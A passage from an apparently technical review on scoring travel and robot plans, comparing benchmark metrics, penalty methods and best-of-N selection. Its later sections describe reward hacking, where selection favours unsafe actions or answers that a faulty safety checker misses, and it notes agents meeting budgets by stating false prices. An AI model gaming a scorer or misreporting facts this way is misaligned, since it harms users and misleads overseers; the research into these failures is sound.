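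In the paper's example, a recommender system gives two places values of 250 and 282. The values add up to 532, so leaving out the first place adds 250/532 = 0.47 to the penalty and leaving out the second adds 282/532 = 0.53. The day lasts 540 minutes, and each minute of travel adds 1/540. Leaving out the place worth 250 therefore adds as much to the penalty as 254 minutes of travel. This exchange rate is a side effect of dividing each penalty by its own maximum and adding the results with equal weights. It also depends on which places are recommended. A third place worth 268 would bring the total to 800 and lower the penalty for leaving out the first place to 0.31.

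This design protects the hard goals, but a good score on one preference can still hide a poor score on another. Ibáñez-Ruiz and colleagues ran 162 randomly generated problems through two solvers, OPTIC and CHOCO. For tourists who wanted a relaxed day, OPTIC's agendas filled 36 per cent of the available time on average, while CHOCO's filled between 64 and 86 per cent, depending on which version of the metric it minimised. The researchers attribute the difference to CHOCO's tendency to favour highly valued places and longer visits.

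The formula probably contributed too. As printed, CHOCO's penalty for failing to leave a relaxed day is 1 divided by the product of free time and total time, both in minutes. In a 540-minute day with at least one free minute, the penalty can't exceed 1/540, so it has almost no influence next to penalties that can reach 1. OPTIC can't handle nonlinear formulas, so the researchers instead used the occupied share of the day, which ranges from 0 to 1.

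For the Omaha group, a solver of this kind could not produce plan C, because it chooses only from places in its data. With the budget as a hard constraint, it could not produce plan B either. But the solver returns nothing when no plan satisfies every hard goal, and the metric assigns no score to a faulty plan from another source. Language models often write faulty plans, so benchmarks for them need a rule for scoring violations.

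### Utility with no deduction for invalid plans

Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *GroupTravelBench*, set 650 tasks in which an agent questions two to six travellers in a group chat and then plans their trip. Language models play the travellers. Each traveller has preferences of four strengths: must, prefer, avoid and reject. A plan earns 2 points for meeting a "must" and 1 for meeting a "prefer". It loses 2 for violating a "reject" and 1 for violating an "avoid". Missing a "must" forgoes the 2 points but brings no further deduction. If $\bar u$ is the travellers' average total, $N$ is their number and $k_s$ is the number of subgroups that split $s$ creates, the group utility is

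$$U_{\text{group}}=\bar u-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s}(k_s-1).$$

Splitting a party in two for an afternoon lowers the plan's score by as much as failing to meet one traveller's weak preference, so a split raises the score whenever it lets the agent meet two more such preferences.

Budgets are scored on the same scale. Exceeding a traveller's budget cap loses a plan 2 points, so one extra attraction that the traveller insisted on offsets the penalty. Suppose plan B takes everyone in the Omaha group over their cap but includes two sights they all insisted on that plan A leaves out. For each person, plan B loses 2 points and gains 4, so it beats plan A by 2 if the plans are otherwise equal. TravelPlanner instead treats the budget as a hard constraint.

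Cheng and colleagues check physical feasibility separately from the utility formula, using nine tests. Among other things, a plan must have a hotel for every night, activities that don't overlap, visits within opening hours and costs that match the search results. A plan is valid only if it passes all nine tests, so one with no hotel on the second night is invalid, but its utility is not reduced.

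DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest utility of the nine models, 10.47, but only 8 per cent of its plans were valid. Qwen3.5-Plus had the highest share of valid plans, 12 per cent, and a utility of 8.63. These low shares are less alarming than they look because a missing cost entry can invalidate a plan, just as a missing hotel can.

Subtracting a penalty for each invalid plan would not easily change the order of the two models. They differ by 1.84 points in utility and by only 4 percentage points in validity, so Qwen3.5-Plus would score higher only if the penalty exceeded 46 points (1.84/0.04), the value of 23 strong preferences per traveller.

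Validity has its own column in the results and is also averaged with three other measures: how completely the agent discovered the travellers' preferences, how evenly utility was spread among the travellers, and a language model's rating of the conversation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro averages 54.6 out of 100 despite 8 per cent validity, because validity has only a quarter of the weight.

Cheng and colleagues leave utility out of the average because they can't compute the best attainable utility for a task, and so can't convert the score to a scale from 0 to 100. All nine models got a higher raw utility on the hard tasks than on the easy ones, although their average on the other measures fell. Utility probably rose because hard tasks involve more cities, and each city adds its own list of preferences to satisfy. A fixed penalty for invalid plans would therefore tend to matter less on the hard tasks.

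### Quality counted only for feasible plans

*WorldTravel* (2026) makes quality conditional on feasibility. Its 150 tasks are set in five European cities and involve more than 15 constraints each on average. The hard constraints are about timing. A visit must start in an available slot, fall within opening hours and last long enough, and the traveller must be able to get from one activity to the next in time. The soft constraints are about choosing the right tickets, working out their cost and picking the right hotel. If $\mathcal F$ is the set of tasks, out of $N$, for which the agent's itinerary satisfies every hard constraint, then

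$$\text{feasibility}=\frac{|\mathcal F|}{N},\qquad \text{soft score}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal F|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal F}\frac{n_S^{(i)}}{|C_S^{(i)}|},$$

where $n_S^{(i)}$ is the number of soft constraints that itinerary $i$ satisfies out of $|C_S^{(i)}|$. A superb itinerary with one timing error lowers feasibility and drops out of the soft score altogether.

The table gives both figures for people, who attempted 30 of the tasks, and for four models that received the travel information as text. The last column is their product, which is the same as giving infeasible itineraries a soft score of zero.

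| Planner | Feasible (%) | Soft score if feasible (%) | Soft score, infeasible = 0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 77.9 | 84.8 | 66.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.7 | 85.3 | 27.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.3 | 73.2 | 15.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.7 | 83.8 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.0 | 83.2 | 6.7 |

On the conditional score, GPT-5.2 slightly outperforms people and Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly matches them. But each planner's score covers a different set of tasks, 49 for GPT-5.2 and 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model's conditional score rises if the tasks it fails are also the ones with difficult soft constraints. When Gemini 3 Pro had to read the information from images of web pages, its feasibility fell from 14.7 to 8 per cent while its soft score rose from 77.3 to 80.4 per cent. With so few feasible itineraries, that rise could also be due to chance.

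*Trip+* has a similar weakness because it rates most aspects of plan quality only on turns where the agent was right to offer a plan instead of asking a question or reporting that no plan exists. One Qwen3.5 model chose the right type of response on 34 per cent of turns and Gemini 3 Flash did so on 87 per cent, but the Qwen model's average plan quality was slightly higher (0.639 against 0.633).

A gate also catches only the faults it checks for. *WorldTravel* treats the choice of hotel as a soft constraint, even when the user names the hotel. Plan C, which uses an invented hotel, could therefore count as feasible and lose only the mark for lodging, unless the missing address also made the plan fail a travel-time check.

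Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ChinaTravel*, apply a gate but keep infeasible plans in the denominator. The benchmark covers trips to ten Chinese cities and includes more than a thousand requests written by people. It has 25 environmental constraints, which also take in several of TravelPlanner's commonsense rules, such as the ban on repeated restaurants. The "logical" constraints are the user's explicit requirements. Shao and colleagues report TravelPlanner's pass rates for the two groups separately and add a conditional logical pass rate:

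$$\text{C-LPR}=\frac{\sum_{p\in P}\mathbb 1[p\text{ passes every environmental check}]\sum_{c\in C_p}\mathbb 1[p\text{ passes }c]}{\sum_{p\in P}|C_p|}.$$

Here $C_p$ contains only the logical constraints. The extra measure guards against plans that meet the user's requirements by misstating facts. An agent can satisfy any budget by writing down false prices. On the 300 easy requests, 70.6 per cent of the plans from one GPT-4o agent met every logical constraint, but none met every environmental one, so its C-LPR was zero. An additive score would have given the agent full credit for the logical constraints it met and deducted something for the environmental failures, so the agent could have ranked well if the environmental weight was small.

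The choice of denominator can change which system ranks first. On the same requests, Shao and colleagues tested a hybrid that uses the language model DeepSeek-V3 to interpret the request and a symbolic search to build the plan. They also tested GPT-4o with repeated feedback from a checker that had access to the exact constraints.

| Measure (%) | Hybrid search | GPT-4o with checker |
|---|---|---|
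| Environmental checks passed | 75.3 | 88.2 |
| Logical checks passed | 70.4 | 95.5 |
| Plans passing every environmental check | 75.3 | 7.7 |
| C-LPR | 70.4 | 7.7 |
| Plans passing everything | 52.6 | 7.0 |

GPT-4o averages 91.9 across the first two rows, against 72.9 for the hybrid, but the hybrid scores far higher on C-LPR and the final pass rate. Dividing C-LPR by the share of plans that pass every environmental check gives a rough conditional score like WorldTravel's. This score is about 93 per cent for the hybrid and 100 per cent for GPT-4o, so GPT-4o also leads on this measure, although it produced only a tenth as many feasible plans.

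The IJCAI-25 Travel Planning Challenge, run by Nanjing University, Huawei and JSAI, adopted *ChinaTravel* as its official benchmark. Ranking entrants requires either one leading measure or weights on several, and with results like these, that choice could reverse the order.

Preferences in ChinaTravel are quantities to maximise or minimise, such as the number of attractions per day or the cost of the hotel, and they have no common scale. Shao and colleagues consider comparisons meaningful only between plans that satisfy all the constraints. When two preferences apply at once, a feasible plan wins if it is better on one and no worse on the other. Any other result is a tie, worth half a point.

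They used this rule to compare plans from a system that took the preferences into account with plans from one that ignored them. The first system's win rate was 0.58 when the preferences were a cheap hotel and a high share of spending on food, but only 0.10 when they were a cheap hotel and short travel times within the city. The rule needs no weights, but it can't rank a plan with a cheaper hotel against one with shorter travel times, a trade-off travellers face.

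### Tolerances instead of weights

*TRIP-Bench* checks plans against four basic feasibility rules, eight rules of sound planning and the user's own constraints. Its strict standard allows no violations, while its loose standard allows up to two planning violations and one broken user constraint, but no breach of basic feasibility.

No penalty weights can reproduce the loose mark, although it resembles a penalised score with a pass threshold. Suppose each planning violation took off $a$ points, each broken user constraint took off $b$, and a plan passed if it lost no more than $T$ points. A plan with two planning violations and one broken user constraint must pass, so $2a+b\le T$. A plan with three planning violations must fail, so $3a>T$, which implies $a>b$. A plan with two broken user constraints must also fail, so $2b>T$, which implies $b>2a$. Since $a$ can't be both more than $b$ and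 less than half of it, no such weights exist. Under the loose mark, an agent can't make up for a second broken user constraint by avoiding all planning violations, as it could under a weighted sum.

Pass rates on the loose and strict marks can differ widely. On the easy tasks, GLM-4.7 with extended reasoning turned off met the loose mark 34 per cent of the time but never met the strict one, so every plan that met the loose mark had at least one fault. GPT-5.2 in the same mode met the loose mark 24 per cent of the time and the strict mark 2 per cent.

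Neither mark reflects the size of a violation, so plan B would tie with a flawless plan under the loose mark even if its overrun were 200 per cent instead of 5. For training, *TRIP-Bench* starts from a graded score, which is zero if the plan breaks any basic feasibility rule and otherwise the share of applicable constraints the plan satisfies. This score separates near misses from poor plans but still ignores the size of each violation.

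Pass rates also become less informative as systems improve. Shao and colleagues report that, within months of TravelPlanner's release, a method combining a language model with a formal solver reached a 97 per cent success rate, against 4 per cent for the language-model baseline. Once nearly every plan passes, systems differ mainly in how good their trips are, which a pass rate doesn't measure.

### Families of rules

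A score built from many checks gives more weight to topics with more checks. *Trip+* counters this for preferences by averaging rule scores within each family of rules, then averaging across families. Each rule scores 1, 0.5 or 0. For example, if a traveller wants a relaxed pace, a plan scores 1 if its busiest day has three attractions, 0.5 if it has four, and 0 if it has five or more.

The published rubric has 11 checks on comfort and pace, four on transport convenience, two on budget and value, and one on interests. Suppose all 18 apply and each counts as one rule. A plan that passes every check on comfort and transport but fails the other three would be comfortable, but overpriced and unrelated to the traveller's interests. Its plain average is 15/18, or 0.83, while its family average is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5.

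The number of families now sets the weights. The single check on interests is worth 0.25, eleven times as much as a check on comfort. If the designers had made weather a separate, fifth family, the interests check would be worth 0.2. Rules that don't apply to a traveller drop out before the averaging, so the weights of the remaining rules also vary between travellers.

The same problem affects violation counts, because one mistake can fail several checks. ChinaTravel has six environmental checks on restaurants and four on accommodation. An invented restaurant might fail the checks on existence, opening hours and price, while an invented hotel might fail those on existence and price. A plain count gives three violations for the restaurant and two for the hotel. Averaging within each category makes them equal, at 3/6 and 2/4. This is an improvement, although most travellers would still consider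 the hotel more important.

Trip+ groups its own feasibility checks in this way, under structure, evidence and operability, but it doesn't group the user's hard constraints. It scores those by the share of checks passed, so each requirement counts for less when the user states more of them, as in *Planner-R1*.

Averaging within families also limits how much any one family can lower the score. This limit is intended for preferences but risky for violations. If ChinaTravel's environmental checks were averaged over their six categories, a plan with no accommodation would lose at most a sixth of its compliance score. One failed restaurant check would count as 1/36 of a unit, so with preference rated from 0 to 10, the dominance condition would require a penalty weight above 360.

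Trip+ also averages feasibility, hard constraints, soft preferences and a simulated traveller's ratings into one figure for plan quality. Suppose plan C fails only one of five evidence checks, because its hotel is invented. Its evidence score falls to 0.8 and its feasibility score to 0.93, which lowers the overall average by less than 0.02. A gain of 0.07 in the soft-preference score would offset that loss.

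The published results also show this kind of trade-off. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.6-27B have nearly equal averages (0.662 and 0.664), although DeepSeek-V4-Pro satisfies more of the users' hard constraints (0.84 against 0.72). Qwen3.6-27B offsets this with higher scores for feasibility (0.75 against 0.68) and soft preferences (0.66 against 0.63).

### Four rules applied to the Colorado plans

Benchmark designers still find a single overall score attractive. *TripScore*, for instance, compares travel benchmarks partly on whether they have a unified score. The table below applies four ways of calculating such a score to the Omaha group's plans: plan A (feasible but dull, $R=5$), plan B (5 per cent over budget, $R=9.5$) and plan C (invented hotel, $R=9$). The additive rule uses the earlier weights of 3, 2 and 2. The product multiplies $R$ by the same compliance shares as before, 0.5 for plan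 B and 0.875 for plan C. The "Mean" column treats the three plans as the output of one agent.

| Rule | A | B | C | Mean | What the rule loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 5 | 7.5 | 6 | 6.2 | Whether a plan is usable: both faulty plans beat A |
| Strict pass | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | Quality: A ties with a feasible plan rated 9 |
| Gate, then $R$ | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.7 | The difference between a small overrun and a missing hotel |
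| Product | 5 | 4.8 | 7.9 | 5.9 | Severity: the missing hotel costs only an eighth of $R$ |

The rules also differ in how much an agent gains by repairing a fault. Suppose it brings plan B within budget by choosing plainer restaurants, which lowers $R$ from 9.5 to 8. The additive score rises from 7.5 to 8, the product from 4.8 to 8, and the gated score from 0 to 8. If the agent replaces plan C's invented hotel with a real but less attractive one, and $R$ falls from 9 to 8, the additive score rises by 2, the gated score by 8, and the product by only about 0.1. If $R$ fell to 7.5 instead, the product would fall, and the agent would score higher under that rule by keeping the invented hotel.

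## Experiments in search: using the score to select plans

A program that searches for plans uses the score both to rank the final plans and to choose which drafts to build on. A draft can be a good starting point even if nobody should follow it.

The term "fitness" comes from this use. In biology, an organism's fitness is its success in leaving offspring. In an evolutionary algorithm, candidates with better scores are more likely to become parents of the next generation. The program creates new candidates by combining parts of several parents (crossover) and making random changes (mutation). For the Omaha group, crossover might take the flights and hotels from one itinerary and the restaurants from another.

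### Classical ways of handling constraints

These algorithms have no built-in way of respecting constraints. Researchers therefore put the constraints either into the fitness score or into the rule that compares candidates. Most penalty methods use a version of

$$F_t(x)=R(x)-\lambda(t)\,V(x),$$

where $V(x)$ is the plan's total violation and $\lambda(t)$ is the penalty weight in generation $t$.

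A static penalty keeps the same weights throughout the search. In 1994, Homaifar, Qi and Lai proposed a version that assigns larger weights to larger violations. The user has to choose many weights in advance, one for each range of violation sizes.

A dynamic penalty grows as the search proceeds. Joines and Houck, also in 1994, used the weight $\lambda(t)=(Ct)^{\alpha}$, with $C=0.5$ and $\alpha$ equal to 1 or 2. With $\alpha=2$, the weight is 1 in generation 2 and 25 in generation 10. Plan B, the attractive trip that is 5 per cent over budget, leads the dull but feasible plan A by 4.5 preference points. It would rank above plan A through generation 4 and below it afterwards. The weight increases on this schedule whether or not the search has found any feasible plans.

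Adaptive penalties do. Hadj-Alouane and Bean changed the weight according to the best candidate of each of the last $k$ generations:

$$\lambda(t+1)=\begin{cases}\lambda(t)/\beta_1 & \text{if all of them were feasible,}\\ \beta_2\,\lambda(t) & \text{if none of them was,}\\ \lambda(t) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Both factors exceed 1, and they differ so that the weight doesn't cycle between the same values. The rule keeps the search near the edge of the feasible region, where the best plan often is. For example, a group may get the most from its trip by spending nearly its whole budget.

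Rejection, also called the death penalty, discards every infeasible candidate. It needs no penalty weight, but it leaves nothing to select from if the whole population is infeasible.

Deb replaced the weight with three rules in 2000. A feasible candidate beats an infeasible one, the better objective wins between two feasible candidates, and the smaller violation wins between two infeasible ones. As a formula for plans, this is

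$$F(x)=\begin{cases}R(x) & \text{if } V(x)=0,\\ R_{\text{worst}}-V(x) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $R_{\text{worst}}$ is the lowest preference score among the feasible plans in the population. No exchange rate between preference and violation is left to choose. The different kinds of violation still have to add up to one $V$, however, so somebody must decide how many repeated restaurants are as bad as a missing hotel.

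Balancing an objective against a penalty is difficult, so Runarsson and Yao (2000), in *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*, leave part of the balancing to chance. Their program repeatedly goes through the list of candidates, comparing neighbours and swapping those in the wrong order. If both are feasible, it compares their objectives. If not, it compares objectives with probability $P_f$ and violations the rest of the time. At $P_f=0.45$, an infeasible plan with a better objective would win 45 per cent of its direct comparisons with a feasible one, so feasibility usually counts for more but an attractive infeasible plan can survive. They tested the method on 13 benchmark problems and concluded that a suitable ranking rule can improve the search on its own.

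The table compares the deterministic methods on one population of five plans. Plans A, B and C have $R=5$, 9.5 and 9, and C includes the invented hotel. Plan D is feasible and has $R=3$, while plan E has $R=10$ and three violations. Every violation has the same weight, and the algorithm keeps up to three plans.

| Method | Plans kept, best first |
|---|---|
| Static penalty, weight 2 | B, C, A |
| Static penalty, weight 11 | A, D, B |
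| Dynamic penalty, generation 2 (weight 1) | B, C, E |
| Dynamic penalty, generation 10 (weight 25) | A, D, B |
| Rejection | A, D |
| Deb's rules | A, D, then B or C |

A weight of 11 satisfies the dominance condition and selects the same plans as Deb's rules, except that preference breaks the tie between B and C. Raising the weight to 25 changes nothing. The book chapter *Constrained Evolutionary Optimization* states more generally that using different penalty methods is equivalent to using different selection schemes. When an algorithm selects by rank, the weight matters only if it changes the order of two candidates.

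The best scheme may also change during the search. *An Adaptive Tradeoff Model for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization* (Wang et al., 2007) uses three schemes at different stages, the last when every candidate is feasible. On 13 test functions, its algorithm matched or beat several leading methods, including stochastic ranking.

### Why infeasible plans can be useful parents

A good feasible plan may be easiest to reach through an infeasible one. Suppose plan A costs $34,900, which is $400 under the Omaha group's budget. A better hotel would raise $R$ from 5 to 8 but add $1,200, putting the plan $800 over budget. Cheaper restaurants would save $1,000 and lower $R$ by 0.5. Making both changes gives a feasible plan that costs $35,100 and scores 7.5.

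A search that makes one change at a time and accepts only improvements may never find the better plan. If it changes the hotel first, the draft is $800 over budget, and a program that rejects infeasible candidates discards it. If it changes the restaurants first, the draft is feasible but scores 4.5, which is worse than plan A. With a penalty of 2, the over-budget draft scores 6, and the program keeps it long enough to change the restaurants. With a penalty of 11, the draft scores −3, and the program probably discards it before then.

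A group that can't spend more than $35,300 still can't use the draft. A penalty weight that is suitable for choosing parents can therefore be much too low for choosing the final plan. A program can apply a moderate penalty during the search and a strict feasibility check to the plan it returns.

### Mind Evolution on TravelPlanner

Language models made this kind of search practical for plans written in ordinary language, because a model can combine or repair itineraries without a formal encoding. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Mind Evolution, which begins with plans that the model writes independently. In each later round, the program selects up to five plans as parents, with higher-scoring plans more likely to be chosen, and shows them to the model with a list of their faults. The model plays two characters, one that criticises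 the parents and one that writes a new plan. Four populations evolve separately but exchange their best plans, for a maximum of 800 candidates per request.

To score travel plans, Lee and colleagues changed TravelPlanner's own script. The original reports whether a plan passes. Theirs adds up a penalty for everything the plan gets wrong, including its format, so the score has the form

$$F(x)=-\sum_k \lambda_k V_k(x),$$

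with a maximum of zero. They don't give the individual weights. There is no preference term, so masking can't occur, because a violating plan has nothing to offset its penalties. The score also can't distinguish a delightful feasible trip from a dreary one, and the search stops at the first plan that reaches zero.

The experiments compared four methods on 180 requests, all using Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024. Best-of-N writes up to 800 independent plans and stops if one passes. Sequential revision starts with 10 plans and revises each for up to 80 turns. The last two columns are averages per request.

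| Method | Requests solved | Success rate (%) | Model calls | Cost (US$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 10 | 5.6 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Best-of-N | 100 | 55.6 | 472 | 0.47 |
| Sequential revision | 149 | 82.8 | 280 | 2.75 |
| Mind Evolution | 172 | 95.6 | 174 | 0.29 |

Using the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro for the remaining requests raised the success rate to 100 per cent, and to 99.9 per cent on a separate set of 1,000 requests.

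The best-of-N row shows that for 80 of the 180 requests, as many as 800 attempts produced no feasible plan. A search that accepted only feasible plans as parents would have had none to use for those requests. Mind Evolution solved at least 72 of the 80, and it must have done so largely by repairing plans that broke the rules.

Written descriptions of each plan's faults also contributed to the result. In tests that added components one at a time, the success rate rose from 76.1 per cent to 91.1 per cent once the model saw these descriptions. The model can work out what to change from "The hotel requires a stay of 30 nights", but not from a score of −3. Best-of-N doesn't use the descriptions, and Lee and colleagues suspect that this is why it did badly on TravelPlanner, where the request doesn't mention the commonsense rules.

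One of their examples closely resembles the choice between plans A and B. Two people want three days in Albany for $2,300. The plan from the single attempt includes a museum, a nature reserve and a tour, but it is $114 (5 per cent) over budget and has other faults. Mind Evolution's plan satisfies every rule, but it has no meals or sights on the first day, one museum on the second, and a flight home at 5.05 a.m. on the third.

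The search also had an unusually good checker, which applied the benchmark's own rules, so a plan that reached zero was correct by definition. For the 1,000 further requests, a language model first extracted the user's requirements from the text, and the results agreed with the official evaluation. A travel agent's software would have to check plans against incomplete data and requirements that it might have extracted incorrectly.

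The evaluation function does reward quality in another task, planning a day of meetings with friends. The published code adds 1 point for each valid meeting and deducts 2 for each invalid one and 10 for each step it can't parse. Two extra valid meetings can offset an invalid one. This does little harm in itself, because the code doesn't advance the clock for an invalid meeting, and deleting the meeting always raises the score by at least 2.

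A plan loses 2 points if a step says to wait until a time already past, but the code then sets the clock back to that time. If this makes three more meetings possible, the plan gains 3 points, for a net gain of 1, so a search that maximises the score would select it over the valid schedule. The program returns the highest-scoring candidate when its rounds run out, so it could return an impossible plan.

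### Failure scores and partial credit

Murray, Dervovic and colleagues (2026), in *GenePlan*, evolve programs that write plans instead of the plans themselves. Each candidate is a Python program that should solve any problem of a given type, such as delivering newspapers or trading goods, in as few actions as possible. Its fitness is the average length of its plans over $n$ training problems, so lower is better:

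$$\hat f(\Phi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i,\qquad \ell_i=\begin{cases}\text{plan length} & \text{if a validator accepts the plan,}\\ F & \text{if the program fails.}\end{cases}$$

$F$ is a failure score much greater than zero. Because the formula averages over problems, $F$ has to outweigh the actions saved on all of them. Suppose one program solves ten problems in 40 actions each, and another solves nine of them in 30 actions each and fails the tenth. The second program has the better average if $F$ is below 130.

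The size of $F$ also affects how often a faulty program becomes a parent. GenePlan picks parents with probability proportional to $e^{-\hat f/T}$, where the temperature $T$ falls from 50 to 10 as the collection of programs grows to 20. With $F=1{,}000$, a program that solves nine problems in 40 actions each and fails the tenth has an average score of 136. At a temperature of 50, it is about a seventh as likely to be picked as a program that solves all ten in 40 actions each. At a temperature of 10, it is about 1/15,000 times as likely. Unlike selection by rank, this rule depends on the differences between scores, so raising $F$ makes a faulty program less likely to be picked even when the ranking stays the same.

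Murray and colleagues also ran the search with every program given the same score, to isolate the score's contribution. They measured quality as the length of the best known plan divided by the length of the program's plan, with zero for a failure. Without meaningful scores, quality fell from 0.98 to 0.11 on an elevator problem, from 0.92 to 0.19 on trading, and from 0.71 to 0.06 on scheduling research work. On the easiest problem, stacking items in a box, quality was 1.00 either way. The full method averaged 0.91 over eight types of problem, close to the 0.93 of a leading conventional planner with a 30-minute limit. The full method solved no instances of Sokoban, a puzzle in which one wrong push can make the goal unreachable.

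A failure score treats every failed problem alike. Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues (2026), in *EvoPlan*, give partial credit instead. Their system plans for robots in a formal language, and a validator runs each plan step by step. The fitness of a plan $\pi$ with $|\pi|$ actions is

$$J(\pi)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the validator accepts the plan,}\\ 0.1+0.7\,k/|\pi| & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

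where $k$ is the number of actions that run before the first failure. An invalid plan scores at most 0.8, so every valid plan beats every invalid one, and the invalid ones still have an order among themselves.

In an example about stacking blocks, the model needed four attempts:

| Attempt | Actions that ran | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 10 | the next action was impossible | 0.31 |
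| 2 | 16 of 16 | all ran, but the goal was not met | 0.80 |
| 3 | 9 of 14 | the next action was impossible | 0.55 |
| 4 | 8 of 8 | valid | 1 |

Attempt 3 consisted of the complete eight-action solution found in attempt 4, followed by six unnecessary actions. It still scored lower than attempt 2, which ran to the end without reaching the goal. Partial credit is therefore only a rough guide to how close a plan is to being correct. That matters less here because the program also shows the model which action failed, and returns a plan only if it is valid.

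Nukapotula and colleagues also compared their population method with a simpler loop that repairs a single plan. On a version of the blocks problem with misleading action names, the population method solved 74 per cent of instances in one reported result and 82 per cent in another, while the loop solved 88 per cent. But the population method produced shorter plans. On 67 instances that both methods solved, its plans exceeded the shortest possible plan by an average of 1.25 actions, compared with 2.24 for the loop. The evidence for learning from invalid plans is therefore clearer than the evidence for keeping a population of them.

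### The best of N under a combined score

Best-of-N selection is the simplest search. The program samples $N$ candidates, scores them and returns the top one, without recombining or repairing any. If a high preference score outweighs the penalty for a violation, the user can therefore receive a faulty plan.

If the scores are correct, the effect of increasing $N$ depends on the penalty weight. Suppose the best plan an agent can write within budget has $R=7$, and the best over budget has $R=10$ and one violation. A large enough sample will contain plans close to both. With a weight of 2, the over-budget plan scores 8 against 7, so the share of selected plans with a violation approaches 100 per cent as $N$ grows. With a weight of 4, it scores only 6, and the share approaches zero. In this example, more sampling therefore makes masking more likely if the weight is below 3, the preference gained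 by breaking the rule, and less likely if it is above 3.

A wrong estimate of the violation causes a different failure. If the database still lists a hotel that closed last month, a plan that uses it has an estimated violation of zero. The penalty is then zero at any weight, so the plan keeps its full score. A feasibility gate would also accept the plan.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates these two failures in an experiment with simulated robots. In an accepted unsafe choice, the checker predicts a violation but the task score outweighs it, while in a missed unsafe choice, the checker fails to predict the violation.

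They used a robot model called π0.5, which turns camera images and instructions into movements, on 60 cases such as placing an apple on a plate without touching obstacles or a simulated human hand. At each decision the model proposed $N$ short sequences of movements, with $N$ ranging from 1 to 75. A physics simulator predicted the next five steps of each, and the program chose the sequence with the highest value of

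$$\hat R=0.5\,\hat S+0.5\,\hat T.$$

The safety score $\hat S$ runs from −1 to 0 and the task score $\hat T$ from −1 to 1. By the published formula, a single violation in one of the five steps lowers $\hat S$ by 0.2 and the total by 0.1. A newly completed grasp raises the total by 0.2, so it can outweigh the violation. The safety weight would have to be more than ten times the task weight for safety always to come first.

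Khattar and colleagues ran each case ten times with an accurate simulator and with three faulty ones. One faulty simulator had object positions wrong by about 10 centimetres, and the others made the robot's arm respond too weakly or too strongly. They used the faulty simulators only for scoring, then ran the chosen movements in the accurate one.

| Selection | Tasks completed safely (%) | Runs with a violation (%) |
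|---|---|---|
| One candidate, no selection | 43.8 | 10.3 |
| Best of 75, accurate checker | 49.8 | 4.5 |
| Best of 75, faulty checkers (average) | 47.0 | 9.1 |

Overall, violations fell by more than half with accurate scores, even though the equal weights allowed task progress to outweigh safety. With faulty scores, they fell by 1.2 percentage points, which is small enough to be due to chance.

Violation rates rose only in groups of tasks that the researchers picked out after seeing the results. In the hardest tasks near people, with a checker that overestimated the arm's response, the rate went from 10 per cent at $N=30$ (5 of 50 runs) to 18 per cent at $N=75$ (9 of 50). It still rose, from 13 to 20 per cent, when the researchers increased the runs per case to 18. In a task about placing a banana, the rate doubled from 40 per cent at $N=5$ to 80 per cent at $N=50$, but each figure comes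 from only 10 runs. With 60 cases, several kinds of error and six values of $N$, some increases would appear by chance.

There is stronger evidence that the scores themselves became misleading. When the checker misjudged positions, the movements it chose at $N=75$ had an average predicted score of 0.190 and a true score of 0.020. Missed unsafe choices also increased with $N$. Khattar and colleagues counted them by applying a gate that takes the movement with the best task score among those with no predicted violation. On the same recorded decisions, the gate chose movements that were actually unsafe 95 times with 5 candidates and 161 times with 75. This comparison slightly favours the smaller number, because the count leaves out 268 decisions where none of the 5 candidates looked safe. With the two faults in the arm's response, missed choices rose from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42.

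Khattar and colleagues fitted new weights for each faulty checker to maximise the true score, but this did not consistently reduce violations, which suggests that the weights were not the main problem. Violations fell from 5.4 to 4.4 per cent where the checker overestimated the arm's response, but rose from 3.2 to 5.1 per cent where it underestimated it. For the checker that got positions wrong, the fitted safety weight was zero, and violations rose from 8.5 to 9.2 per cent. Its safety predictions were apparently so poor that fitting produced a higher score without them.

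Choosing at random among the high-scoring movements, instead of always taking the top one, reduced violations from 7.8 to 5.2 per cent for one fault in the arm's response and from 9.5 to 7.2 per cent for the other. This makes sense if the highest scores are often the most overestimated.

### The best of N behind a faulty safety check

In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) study missed violations in a selection procedure that uses no penalty weight. The procedure samples $N$ answers from a language model, discards those that a learned safety filter scores below a threshold, and returns the remaining answer with the highest learned quality score. The filter is a feasibility gate, so a high quality score can't compensate for failing it. But a high quality score can help an unsafe answer get selected if the filter passes it by mistake.

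Two things have to go wrong. The filter must let an unsafe answer through, and the quality score must then put it above the safe ones. In the worst case, a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all sampled answers are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than any safe answer. The program then returns an unsafe answer whenever the sample contains at least one of them, which has probability

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^N.$$

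For $\varepsilon=0.01$ this is 63 per cent at $N=100$ and 99 per cent at $N=500$. A filter that is nearly always right can still fail when many plans are sampled, because the search selects for cases where a mistake coincides with a high score.

Unsafe candidates can be selected more often as the number of draws, $N$, grows, even if they are worse on average. In a toy simulation, 39 per cent of candidates were safe and passed the filter, 1 per cent were unsafe and passed, and the filter rejected the rest. The safe candidates had a true quality of 0.8 and the unsafe ones 0.2, but the quality estimates for the unsafe ones were five times as noisy. About 2 per cent of the returned candidates were unsafe at $N=1$, and 99.96 per cent were at $N=8{,}192$, because with that many draws the highest estimate almost always came from the noisier group.

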